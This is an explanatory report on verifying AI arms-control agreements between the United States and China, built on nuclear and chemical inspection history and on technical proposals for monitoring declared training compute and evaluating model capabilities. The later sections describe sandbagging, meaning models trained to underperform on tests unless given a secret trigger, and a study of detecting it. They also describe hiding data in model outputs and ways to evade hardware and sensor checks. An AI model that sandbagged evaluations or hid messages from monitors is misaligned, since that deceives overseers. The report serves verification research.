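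Saddam's life depended on the same places that inspectors most needed to see. He lived in palaces large enough to hide weapons work, and the security service that protected him had also concealed the weapons programmes. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved such sites. On captured tapes, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. In December 1998 American and British forces bombed Iraq for four days, and their targets included the security service.

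Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction of inspectors as evidence of hidden weapons, although Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. Some intelligence analysts suggested that fear for the regime might partly explain the obstruction.

The episode also weakens the case for removing the tradeoff by having a neutral body inspect and report only whether the state complied. The teams in Iraq worked for the United Nations, and an American agency still infiltrated them. An international AI inspectorate could face the same problem, because it would need experts in advanced chips and models, many of whom would come from the United States and China. The IAEA deals with a milder version of this by letting a state object to individual inspectors, though a state can abuse that right to keep out the most experienced ones.

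The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a more recent reason for caution. It gave inspectors wide access to the country's reactors and centrifuge plants but did not provide for monitoring military bases, including those where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Coe and Vaynman think a deal was possible only with this omission, because visits to bases could have given an attacker targets. They cite a 2015 newspaper article by the political scientist Austin Long, titled "If You Really Want to Bomb Iran, Take the Deal".

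In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran, including enrichment plants that the IAEA had been inspecting. Iranian officials accused the agency of helping to bring about the attack. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation, and the inspectors left within days. Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo in September on steps towards resuming inspections, and inspectors returned to some undamaged sites. Iran ended that agreement in November, after earlier UN sanctions came back into force and the IAEA's board passed a resolution demanding information. Before the strikes, the agency estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, or roughly ten significant quantities. The agency's checks on this material were still overdue in 2026.

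It is hard to say how much inspection helped the attackers. Western intelligence services had found the underground plant at Fordow before inspectors first entered it in 2009. But a government deciding whether to open its data centres will notice that Iran's plants were bombed despite being inspected, and that the public inspection reports described what was in them.

The United States has refused inspection too. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 with no means of verification, and from 1995 its members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft on the grounds that it would not improve Washington's ability to detect cheating and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. On that reasoning, the protocol failed both of Coe and Vaynman's tests.

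Biology makes that argument plausible. Daley notes that a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and that it sits in a building full of valuable processes unrelated to weapons. The negotiations also failed because of ordinary disputes, including one over export controls. The United States had secrets to protect as well. That September the *New York Times* revealed secret American projects on defence against germ weapons, one of which had built a small plant from commercially available equipment to see whether a terrorist could do it. The government considered the work legal, but a foreign inspector might have taken it for a breach. A secret project in which a state attacks its own networks to find their weaknesses could look equally suspicious.

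### What rivals have let in

Some rivals have nonetheless let each other's inspectors in. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage. Vaynman and Volpe found that the same officials also thought inspection would give Moscow less reason to attack, because it could confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb. Inspection put nuclear technology secrets at risk, but a visitor to a reactor could learn little about the army. West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969.

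The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty went much further. Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed it in 1987, and their countries destroyed about 2,700 missiles under it. Satellites could not reliably track such missiles, which moved on trucks and could travel at night, so in the early 1980s the United States had proposed inspections at any time and in any place. The Soviet Union refused. American officials then decided that they could not accept the proposal either, because it could bring Soviet inspectors near American stealth technology and radar.

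The final treaty allowed American inspectors to live beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, about 1,000 km east of Moscow, for thirteen years. Up to 30 at a time watched the gates around the clock, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and went on making the SS-25, which was allowed and had a first stage much like the SS-20's. The Americans could measure vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, and they installed an X-ray scanner that could show which type was inside without revealing the technical details of the permitted one.

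So inspections at Votkinsk revealed the number and size of the missiles leaving the plant, but very little about how they worked. Coe and Vaynman add that Soviet leaders had come to see inspection as less dangerous, because the Politburo now believed that the armed forces opposed it mainly to hide waste and incompetence. In that case, a visit would embarrass the generals without making the country easier to attack. New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, an introduction to Vaynman's 2026 book, describes a broader version of this argument, in which uncertainty caused by domestic political change, such as a new leader, can make arms control possible.

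The INF treaty also ended inspections in 2001, a limit that Vaynman and Volpe see as a way to restrict what each side could learn over time. Americans stayed at Votkinsk under another treaty until 2009, but Russia would not let them stay longer. Under the next treaty, New START, Russia only had to give notice before a new missile left the factory.

New START, in force from 2011, allowed the United States and Russia 18 inspections each a year, and they carried out more than 300 in total. At a missile base, the inspectors chose one deployed missile, and the hosts opened its nose so the inspectors could count the warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads first to hide their design. Each side already knew from satellites and exchanged data where the other's silos were, and submarines on patrol stayed hidden, so even perfect knowledge of the bases would not have let either side safely strike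 first.

The United States and Russia stopped New START inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia blocked their return in 2022. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* records that Russia suspended its participation in the treaty's transparency process a year after it invaded Ukraine. The treaty expired in February 2026. But in a 2021 article for War on the Rocks, Naomi Egel and Jane Vaynman argued from a wider range of cases that states have reached arms control agreements both when tensions were high and when they were low.

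On paper, the Chemical Weapons Convention goes further than either missile treaty. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not. Inspectors can arrive at the border with as little as 12 hours' notice, and the accused state has no right to turn them away. Only a three-quarters vote of the convention's executive council can stop the inspection. Inside the site, the host can use managed access, meaning agreed limits that protect unrelated secrets. It can cover equipment, shut down computers and limit inspectors to a few rooms chosen at random, but it must make every reasonable effort to answer the accusation in some other way.

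Yet for more than 25 years after the convention took effect in 1997, no member requested a challenge inspection. After the poisoning of Sergei Skripal in Salisbury in 2018, Britain blamed Russia but asked the convention's inspectors only to confirm which poison the attacker had used. A government that demands a challenge inspection risks finding nothing and facing a demand in return. The United States also weakened its own commitment with a 1998 law that allows the president to refuse any inspection that may threaten national security and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country for analysis.

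The convention's routine inspections work better. International inspectors visit ordinary chemical plants, and they monitored declared stockpiles until the owners had destroyed them. Vaynman and Volpe note that the chemical industry pressed for limits on the plant visits, and got them, to protect its trade secrets. AI companies would surely press for similar limits.

| Arrangement | What inspectors could see | What stayed hidden | What happened |
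|---|---|---|---|
| INF, at Votkinsk | Number and size of missiles leaving one factory | Design of permitted missiles | Ran for its full thirteen years |
| New START | Number of warheads on a chosen missile | Warhead design, submarines at sea | Inspections stopped in 2020 and never resumed |
| Chemical challenge inspection | In principle, any suspected site | Whatever managed access protects | Nobody used it |

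### Washington and Beijing in 2026

Nothing the United States and China agreed on AI in 2026 came close to any of these. In May, the two presidents decided that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). They took a more practical step when Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, agreeing to establish a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House also promised that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, would meet by November.

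A channel of this kind could be valuable in a crisis. If one country's AI agent broke into the other's systems without orders from any official, a quick explanation might prevent retaliation. But through the channel, each government learns only what the other chooses to tell it.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is vaguer. In it, Xi calls for the two countries to guard against the risks of AI and keep it under human control, but the article does not mention the armed forces. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in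 *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

A requirement that a human approve an AI system's recommendations would be very hard to verify. An officer who weighs a recommendation for ten minutes leaves the same log entry as one who approves it without reading it. The government could also switch off the approval request in its software the day after an inspector left.

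On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin jointly declared that a nuclear war must never be fought. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, note that the declaration contained no arms-control commitments. China has long resisted formal nuclear talks, arguing that its arsenal is far smaller than those of the United States and Russia. It might apply the same reasoning to AI, since a country that is behind has less to gain from freezing the current ranking and more to lose by revealing how far behind it is.

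On 30 November the UK Prime Minister's Office announced, in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, that Andy Burnham would use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a wider agreement called the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, beneficial use and independent checks. Independent checks are the closest of these to inspection, and AI companies already admit outside evaluators. But an evaluator can be independent of a company without being independent of its government, so a Chinese auditor's report on a Chinese laboratory would do little to reassure the US government.

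Diplomats could also agree to more than their governments can carry out. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise the next steps, leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process".

### How much access a great power might give

American sceptics think AI arms control is misguided. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank near Washington, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) predict that China would sign an agreement in order to cheat on it. They expect that American courts would hold American companies to the terms, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies could ignore them. They write that chips, weights and engineers are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings".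 (They disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote this part of the article, with their editing.) They would rather deny China advanced chips and chipmaking machines, and have the United States develop AI as fast as possible.

Their historical argument concerns politics more than detection. After the First World War, the Allies knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but took no effective action. Coe and Vaynman use the same case to show that intrusive inspection worked, since even the French, who were inclined to be strict, admitted that it had let them check German compliance. These accounts are compatible because the inspectors could see what Germany was doing, but the governments that received their reports lacked the will to act. Germany had also accepted inspection as a defeated country, and neither the United States nor China is one. The National Institute for Public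 Policy (August 2026) adds that Washington tends to overlook violations to preserve an agreement.

The sceptics are less convincing on hardware. They say that nobody can inspect or cap computing power, yet they want the United States to control access to it, from the factory to chips that customers have already installed. To do that, officials would need to know where the chips are, which is the first thing an AI inspectorate would want to know. However, the United States can restrict sales with the help of a few allies, whereas counting the chips inside a Chinese data centre requires China's consent or very good espionage.

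*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, is more hopeful. Its twelve authors include Chinese and Western researchers. They discuss how to turn goals into claims that the two countries could check, and group verification methods into those based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They acknowledge that some methods are more mature than others, and that finding arrangements acceptable to both sides will take more research, testing and work with the authorities. The paper is evidence that experts from the two countries can discuss verification publicly and in some detail, though it does not commit either government to anything.

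The two camps disagree mainly about whether the United States and China both want restraint. If China regards a lead in AI as indispensable, better inspection will not persuade it to stop pursuing one. Daley leaves this open and considers a weaker bargain, in which each side declares its largest training runs in advance and accepts some monitoring, but can still go ahead with them. This could suit two rivals who fear surprise and doubt that a small lead would last, but not a leading state that expected to gain a permanent advantage, because advance warning would help the other side catch up. Nuclear inspections relied partly on each side knowing that it could destroy the other whatever the inspectors found, and states may not have that reassurance with AI.

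Governments have let adversaries inspect them. American officers lived outside a Soviet missile factory, and Russian officers counted warheads on American missiles. But none of the five recognised nuclear powers has let a rival search freely through its territory in peacetime. The inspections they accepted were reciprocal, limited to agreed places and objects, and designed to hide whatever the other side did not need to see. As New START showed, a state can quickly withdraw such access when relations collapse.

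By that standard, the United States and China might one day let each other count chips at a few declared commercial training sites, if both wanted limits and had an equally narrow way to check what the chips had done. They would be much less likely to admit each other to a data centre run by an intelligence service, which is where a government would be most likely to train a model to attack its rival's networks.

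## Checking declared computers without exposing their contents

An inspector would need to examine code, training data and weights to find out what a state had done with the chips at a declared site, but these are what the owner most wants to keep secret. Inspectors of nuclear warheads face a similar problem, and their answer has shaped most proposals for verifying AI.

Suppose two countries agree to dismantle warheads, and an inspector wants to confirm that a sealed container holds a real one. A gamma-ray detector could confirm this, because plutonium emits gamma rays at characteristic energies, and their relative strengths show whether it is weapons grade. But the full measurement could reveal details of the design. Chambers (2020), in *Non Proliferation Nuclear Forensics*, describes the usual solution, an information barrier. The equipment checks for a substantial quantity of material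 of the right grade and shows the inspector only a yes or no.

Britain and Norway built such a barrier and tried it out in an exercise. According to Hoibraten (2011), in *UK Norway Vertic Collaboration*, each country made a prototype from a design they had agreed together. A control unit processed the detector's signal and showed a green light if fissile material was present and a red light if it was not. (A cobalt source stood in for the plutonium.)

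Whoever builds such a box can rig it, so that it shows green for an empty container if the host builds it, or records the whole measurement for the inspectors to take home if they do. The two countries therefore kept the design as simple as possible and used cheap commercial parts. Even so, Hoibraten warns that the barrier is only as good as the parties' trust in it. A data centre is far harder to trust than a gamma-ray detector. According to the forum post *If you can't trust, then verify*, decades of talks between Washington and Moscow never produced a chip design that both sides trusted, because each feared that the other's spies would tamper with it.

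### One training run, step by step

A hypothetical treaty forbids training runs above 10²⁶ operations. A state declares a run of 8 × 10²⁵ operations, which would take 32,000 H100 chips about 72 days. The procedure below follows Harack and colleagues' scheme, with invented numbers.

Inspectors first compare the building with its plans, count the chips, trace the cables and seal the equipment. Cameras, microphones and vibration sensors can then show whether anyone has opened a rack, without revealing what the chips are calculating. Inspectors also confirm that data can leave only through cables they monitor.

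Chip failures make the seals inconvenient, because technicians have to open the racks to make repairs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) uses a rate of one hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours, based on Meta's training of Llama 3. At that rate, our site would have about 15 failures a day. An inspector would have to watch each repair, or the Verifier would have to accept that technicians had been inside the racks unobserved.

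As the run proceeds, the data centre produces cryptographic commitments. A commitment fixes what someone has written without revealing it. Suppose a company wants to bid 4,200 dollars at an auction but does not trust the auctioneer to keep the bid secret. It writes down the bid followed by a long random number, calculates a digital fingerprint of the whole text, and hands over only the fingerprint. After the auction closes, the company reveals the text. Anyone can then recalculate the fingerprint and confirm that the bid did not change. Without the random number, the auctioneer could calculate the fingerprint of every likely bid and see which one matched.

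In our run, the state commits in this way to the training code, the data and a copy of the weights every ten minutes. The Verifier receives about 10,000 sets of fingerprints, and the state keeps the files. If each copy of the weights is one terabyte, the state needs ten petabytes of storage for them, which costs little compared with 32,000 chips.

The Verifier also needs to check the initial weights, because a state that could choose them freely could take a model it had already trained in secret and present it as new. Harack and colleagues suggest generating these weights from a source of random numbers that the Verifier can check.

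Next, the Verifier picks some ten-minute segments at random. It must do this after receiving the fingerprints, because a state that knew the choice in advance could fake all the other segments. The state sends the encrypted files for the chosen segments to a neutral data centre that the two sides have built together, preferably in a third country, and guard jointly. Computers there confirm that the files match the fingerprints, repeat the segment, and compare the resulting weights with those on record. If the chips had been training something else, the state would have had to invent the record, and repeating the segment from the invented inputs would not produce the recorded weights.

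A fairly small sample is enough. If the state has faked a fraction f of the segments, the chance that k random checks find at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 5 per cent of the segments were faked, 60 checks would expose the fraud about 95 per cent of the time. Repeating 60 of the 10,000 segments would take 0.6 per cent of the original computing, or about 190 chips working for as long as the run. Detecting fraud in a smaller share of the segments takes more checks. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that detecting false entries in 0.1 per cent of records with 96 per cent confidence takes 3,200 checks. That would mean repeating almost a third of the run, unless the state divided its record into shorter segments and stored more copies of the weights.

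Repeating a calculation honestly does not always give exactly the same result. Chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and these small differences build up. The Verifier therefore has to tolerate some mismatch, and a dishonest state could hide something within it. This problem is shrinking. Cankaya and colleagues point out that the Chinese company DeepSeek released software in 2026 that makes a leading model's calculations repeatable, apparently with little loss of speed.

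Repeating segments shows that the declared work took place, but the chips may also have had time for something else. Scher and Thiergart describe a second check, called compute accounting, in which the Verifier adds up the confirmed work and checks whether enough chip-hours remain for a violation. Suppose the state exaggerated the time its declared work needed and kept 5 per cent of the capacity for a secret project. That is 4 × 10²⁴ operations, well below a limit of 10²⁶. If training efficiency triples each year, however, in three years that will be enough for a model that needs 10²⁶ today. The Verifier would therefore have to account for the capacity to within a few per cent, which requires knowing how fast the chips could have done the declared work. Researchers have not yet solved the problem of estimating that speed.

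At the end, the neutral centre releases a yes or a no and deletes the files. If the software cannot settle a question, people might have to look at the files, and they would remember what they saw. Harack and colleagues suggest that these assessors might send out only a yes or no for each judgement, perhaps using flags visible from far outside the building, and in extreme cases might live in isolation for years afterwards. The researchers think such a severe arrangement would rarely be workable.

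A check made after the run may also come too late. If the state has already trained and copied the model, detecting the forbidden run provides, as Daley puts it, "information, not a warning". The two sides could instead examine the training plan before unlocking the chips. Or the hardware could encrypt the finished weights with a key from each side, so that the state could not use its model until the Verifier was satisfied. A government might refuse the second method because it would give the Verifier considerable power over an expensive asset.

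The whole procedure depends on the neutral data centre, and Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". Harack and colleagues believe that construction of the centre could start immediately, but they know of no public solution to its security problems and doubt that more than a few institutions, if any, could withstand sustained attack by the most capable states. The centre would attract such attacks because it would hold samples of both countries' best models.

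### Existing chips or new network hardware

Harack and colleagues describe two ways to produce the commitments. The first uses confidential computing, a security feature already present in some AI chips, including the H100. The chip keeps data encrypted and uses a secret key stored inside it to sign a statement of which code it is running. A Verifier that trusts the key can trust the statement without seeing the code.

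This feature protects a customer who rents chips in somebody else's data centre. In an arms agreement, the suspected party owns the chips and can do what it likes to them. SecurityWeek reports that researchers at Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology, with physical access to a machine, extracted keys that could also defeat the protection on Nvidia's AI chips. Intel (2025) responded that its protections are not meant to stop physical attacks of this type. That is reasonable for a company selling to ordinary customers, but a treaty would have to add constant surveillance of the hardware.

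The second way leaves the AI chips unchanged and puts new devices on the network cables to calculate fingerprints of the data passing through them. Cankaya and colleagues have published the most detailed design, which places the devices where a data centre connects to the outside world and requires no processor that both sides would have to trust. A passive optical splitter, which divides the light in a fibre, gives the state a copy of everything the device sends to the Verifier. The state can therefore confirm that only fingerprints leave the building, but it cannot alter them unnoticed.

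The device also has to overwrite parts of each message that could carry a hidden signal, and it needs random numbers to do so. If either side alone supplied the numbers, it could hide a signal in them. Each side therefore commits to a number before either reveals its choice. In the simplest case, each picks 0 or 1, and the result is 0 if the choices match and 1 if they differ. Neither side can control the result, because neither knows the other's choice until its own is fixed.

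| | Confidential computing | New network hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Readiness | On sale in recent chips, but vulnerable to an owner with physical access | A design made largely of familiar parts, which still needs testing as a whole |
| Cost | Low where chips are recent; insecure chips may need replacing | A small team for a few months to build a demonstration; cost at full scale unknown |
| What the Verifier must trust | The chip's maker, and the secrecy of its keys | Its own device, and the inspectors' finding that there is no other way out |
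| What the inspected state must trust | That the maker left no back door for the Verifier | Its own device, and its copy of what the Verifier receives |

For two rivals, the network route looks better in the long run. Under the first method, the Chinese operators of a data centre full of American chips would have to trust an American company, and American inspectors would have to trust Huawei if the chips were Huawei's. Cankaya and colleagues cite an April 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which found that no single technique gives enough assurance about a chip's design and manufacture against a highly capable adversary. Network devices can be simpler and can be made in older factories that both sides could supervise.

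The network design also has a serious gap. It controls what leaves the data centre but does not directly prevent secret work inside. A model's ordinary answers to customers could also contain hidden messages. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, these messages could carry a very large model out of a busy data centre in less than three days. They expect repeatable calculations to close most of this gap.

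Scher and Thiergart favour a cruder measure that requires no access to code. Engineers would arrange chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones outside it. The slow connections could carry text answers to customers, but not the much larger flow of data that chips exchange when they train a large model together. Inspectors would learn almost nothing secret, but the restriction would also hamper permitted training.

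### Six layers

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes using six verification methods at once because every method has weaknesses. The paper draws on existing literature and 18 expert interviews, and considers only computing that uses thousands of chips for months.

| Layer | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Which code and data the chips used | Untrusted suppliers; insecure chips may need replacing |
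| Network taps | Traffic between chips that does not fit the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether declared work accounts for all the computing | Unsolved technical problems; needs a trusted cluster for analysis |
| Whistleblowers | Violations that staff know about | Depends on how many accomplices there are, and how loyal |
| Interviews with staff | Accounts that contradict each other | Some people lie well |
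| National intelligence | Evidence gathered without the state's consent | Hard for third parties to check |

If a state extracts the keys from its chips and signs false statements about a secret training run, the first layer will miss the run. But the chips still exchange data, so a network tap might record traffic that does not fit the declared work, and the power meters might show more calculation than that work needs. The state could falsify those readings too, but it would need more engineers, each of whom could talk to a whistleblower programme or a foreign spy. This strengthens the staff layers, which are weakest when very few people know the secret.

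The benefit depends on the layers failing for different reasons. If each layer independently had a 40 per cent chance of exposing a violation, all six together would miss it less than 5 per cent of the time. If the state evaded all three hardware layers, the other three would miss the violation 22 per cent of the time. If it staffed the site with a few dozen loyal intelligence officers, whistleblowing and interviews might fail together.

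Baker and colleagues expect that states will probably be able to evade the hardware layers until research on those layers makes substantial progress. The staff layers could start sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work. It is encouraging that Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified, but many of the technologies those answers rely on did not exist when they wrote.

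### Drones before data centres

Early work on verifying military AI focused on weapons. In *AI Verification*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Mittelsteadt (2021) asked how an inspector could confirm that a human, and not an AI system, controls a drone's decision to fire. Reading all the drone's software would be slow, and no military would allow it. Mittelsteadt proposed opening only the firing mechanism, a "verification zone" where inspectors could read the code and trace where its commands came from. Everything else, including the operating system, could stay secret in a "quarantine zone", and inspectors would assume that AI controlled it. If a command to fire could come from the quarantine zone, the drone would fail the inspection. Inspectors would keep a fingerprint of the approved code to detect later changes.

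Mittelsteadt presented these as starting points for engineers. The larger studies that followed concentrated on data centres, where the equipment stays in one place and a government may tolerate a monitor. Progress on weapons has been slight. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* compares verifying such a model with telling apart the SS-20 and SS-25 missiles. Inspectors could distinguish the missiles by their neutron emissions, but the article finds no comparable physical measurement for a military AI model. A fingerprint can show that a drone's software has not changed since the last inspection, but the owner can replace the software once the inspector has gone. The owner would also have little reason to let anyone check a drone during a war.

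Harack and colleagues suggest a compromise for military computing that does not need to be airborne. Both sides would inspect a small data centre inside a shipping container and seal it. The armed forces could then hide it wherever they liked while it continued to send evidence of what it was doing. However, the container's sensors might reveal its location. A rival could set off small tremors in several places, note exactly when the sensors registered each one, and use the timings to locate the container.

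### Separating the answer from the secret

The green light in the warhead exercise reveals very little because the inspector sees it once. An AI agreement would involve many answers over many years, which together could reveal a great deal. If a Verifier may repeatedly choose a figure and ask whether a site's power consumption exceeds it, 20 yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one value among a million. Even a series of passes, with no figures, could show a rival how often a laboratory starts a large run.

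Daley therefore proposes filterability, the requirement that evidence of compliance be separable from everything else an inspector might learn, both technically and in the way the inspecting body works. The inspected state must also be able to audit what the inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. Before the system started, its operators would have to state what each instrument could reveal, test each one with repeated questions and in combination with other data, and limit how long anyone could store the results.

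Harack and colleagues note that very fast power readings from a single chip can leak the data it is processing, even when confidential computing is switched on. Combined readings do not pose the same risk, but they still help the Verifier estimate how much computing took place. A filterable system would supply only the combined figure and let the state confirm that the meter recorded nothing more detailed.

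The optical splitter in Cankaya and colleagues' design already meets part of this requirement, since it gives the state its own copy of everything that passes down one cable. The state cannot tell from this copy what the Verifier will deduce by combining the messages with satellite pictures and job advertisements, or by analysing them again in ten years with better AI. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) observes that people who monitor arms agreements tend to dislike having their work called intelligence collection, though many recognise the connection.

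Daley reports that researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but says that whether monitoring of frontier computing can be filterable against a hostile state "remains conjecture". Until someone shows that it can, governments may have to let more inspectors into the building, even though the technology is being developed because of fears about what inspectors would see. Scher and Thiergart consider additional inspectors a substitute for much of the missing technology.

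Even if the technology succeeds, it may not be able to verify some declared work. Many AI systems now do much of their work using outside tools such as the internet, and Harack and colleagues warn that their scheme cannot by itself verify a model that does this. The neutral centre can repeat a calculation, but it cannot make every website respond as it did the first time, and an internet connection also gives the model a way to send data out.

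The procedure also tests only whether a declaration is correct, not whether it is complete. Commitments, repeated segments and power meters produce no evidence about a data centre that the state left off its list. For this reason, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which catalogues 28 possible verification methods, separates those for finding covert projects from those for checking declared chips.

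## Showing that an AI model lacks a capability

Suppose the inspected state hands over a finished model, perhaps in the neutral data centre, and says that the model cannot break into a defended network without human help. The inspectors build a practice network and let the model attack it 12 times, and every attack fails.

If the attempts are independent and the model succeeds with probability p, the chance of 12 failures in a row is (1 − p)¹². That chance stays above 5 per cent until p reaches about 22 per cent, so the inspectors can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the model succeeds less often than that. After n failures and no successes, the highest success rate they cannot exclude is

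1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

An attacker who can keep trying needs only a much lower success rate on each attempt. The inspectors would have to watch about 5,800 attempts fail before they could be confident that 100 attempts would have less than a 5 per cent chance of producing at least one break-in.

Inspectors might be able to run enough tests to show that a model lacks a capability, because computers can repeat a test with little effort. But this conclusion would assume that the model performed as well as it could with the best available tools, and that nobody will improve it afterwards.

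### Drawing out the best performance

Elicitation means trying to get a model's best performance in a test. Testers decide how to word the task, which tools to supply and how long the model may work. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites earlier work by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in which these choices affected results on some tasks much more than the model version did.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) is a large study from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. The researchers let six models use far more tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, than testers usually allow. The models could also summarise their earlier work when they ran out of space, and submit new answers repeatedly. Each model attempted every task ten times, and in half of those attempts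 it was told whether its answers were right.

| Test | Usual budget, in tokens | Extended budget | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (work at a computer's command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
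| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The averages are rough because gains varied widely between models and the mathematics test had only 12 problems. The gains in the third and fourth rows may also be small because the budgets were already large. Still, on two of the five tests, a score from the usual budget would have understated the models' capability by about 12 points.

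The researchers also used results from AISI's hacking tests, which matter more for our example. On a set of 71 hacking puzzles, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. If a model's score is low but still rising at the limit, inspectors can conclude only that the model can do at least that well. They learn more when the score has levelled off. On The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, the oldest of five models stopped improving early despite a limit of 100 million tokens, and the researchers think it had probably reached the limit of its ability. They warn, though, that other tools or other ways of using the same number of tokens might have produced larger gains.

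Feedback also helped. On the expert questions, repeated submissions raised the success rate by 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when it was not. An intruder usually gets such feedback, for example by seeing whether a stolen password works, so inspectors should give it to the model too.

McFadyen and colleagues chose simple methods that would work on any test. A state that had spent two years building software around its own model would probably get better performance from it than inspectors could in a two-week visit, and the state would have no reason to lend them the software.

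Later training can also make a negative result obsolete. According to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, AISI tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a 32-step attack. The earlier version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and the newer one in 6 of 10. Chance could explain that difference with so few attempts. But the newer version also got through a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had ever done so. Both versions had the same name, so a test report should identify the weights file by its digital fingerprint.

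### A model that holds back

So far this section has assumed that the model performs as well as it can in tests. A state that wanted to hide a capability could train the model to do badly in them, which researchers call sandbagging. A model might also learn to do this without anyone intending it.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to see whether testers could identify models that perform below their ability. One team prepared five models. Two underperformed in tests unless they received a secret trigger, one across many subjects and the other only on hacking puzzles. The remaining three performed at their full ability, though some had odd habits, such as switching languages, that might arouse suspicion. A second team of three or four people had to identify the underperformers without knowing how the first team had trained the models.

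The testers first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, varying the models' instructions and looking for signs of deception in their internal calculations. They classified one model in five correctly. They estimated a more than 90 per cent chance that each honest model was sandbagging, and wrote that they were confident only one model should be released, which was in fact the broad underperformer.

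The testers then had another 80 person-hours in which they could also train the models. Training exposed the broad underperformer and cleared one honest model. However, the testers ran out of time before training any model on the hacking puzzles, and they dropped their earlier, correct suspicion of the model that was hiding its hacking ability. They got two out of five right, while guessing would have got two or three.

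The training method worked better than that score suggests. Later analysis showed that training on a single correct worked example from the same test restored full performance in both underperforming models, while training on other kinds of task did not. But honest models sometimes improved too, so a jump in the score did not prove that a model had been underperforming deliberately.

An arms agreement could avoid this ambiguity by limiting the score a model may reach after inspectors train it. Inspectors would then not have to decide whether the state had cheated or the model had only needed more training, because in either case the ability was easy to obtain. But they would need a correct example to train the model on. Taylor and colleagues took theirs from a stronger model, which inspectors testing a state's best model might not have. If inspectors used thousands of examples instead of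 one, they might also teach the model the skill they were looking for.

The contest imitates a dishonest developer fairly well, since one team built models to fool the other. But it involved only one team of testers, and both underperformers came from the same original model. The rules also barred the first team from training its models to defeat the tools that examine internal calculations, a restriction a state would not face. Taylor and colleagues warn that models with a trigger of this kind may be easier to unlock than models that hold back for other reasons.

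### What Rice's theorem forbids

If tests can miss so much, inspectors might prefer a mathematical proof that the model lacks the capability. People who think such a proof is impossible sometimes cite Henry Gordon Rice's 1953 theorem, which concerns properties of what a program computes rather than how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every possible program whether it has the property.

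No checker can tell, for every program, whether it ever prints the word "attack". If one could, it could also tell whether any program eventually stops. We would silence the program's output and add an instruction at the end to print "attack", so the modified program would print the word only if the original stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can tell whether a program stops for all programs.

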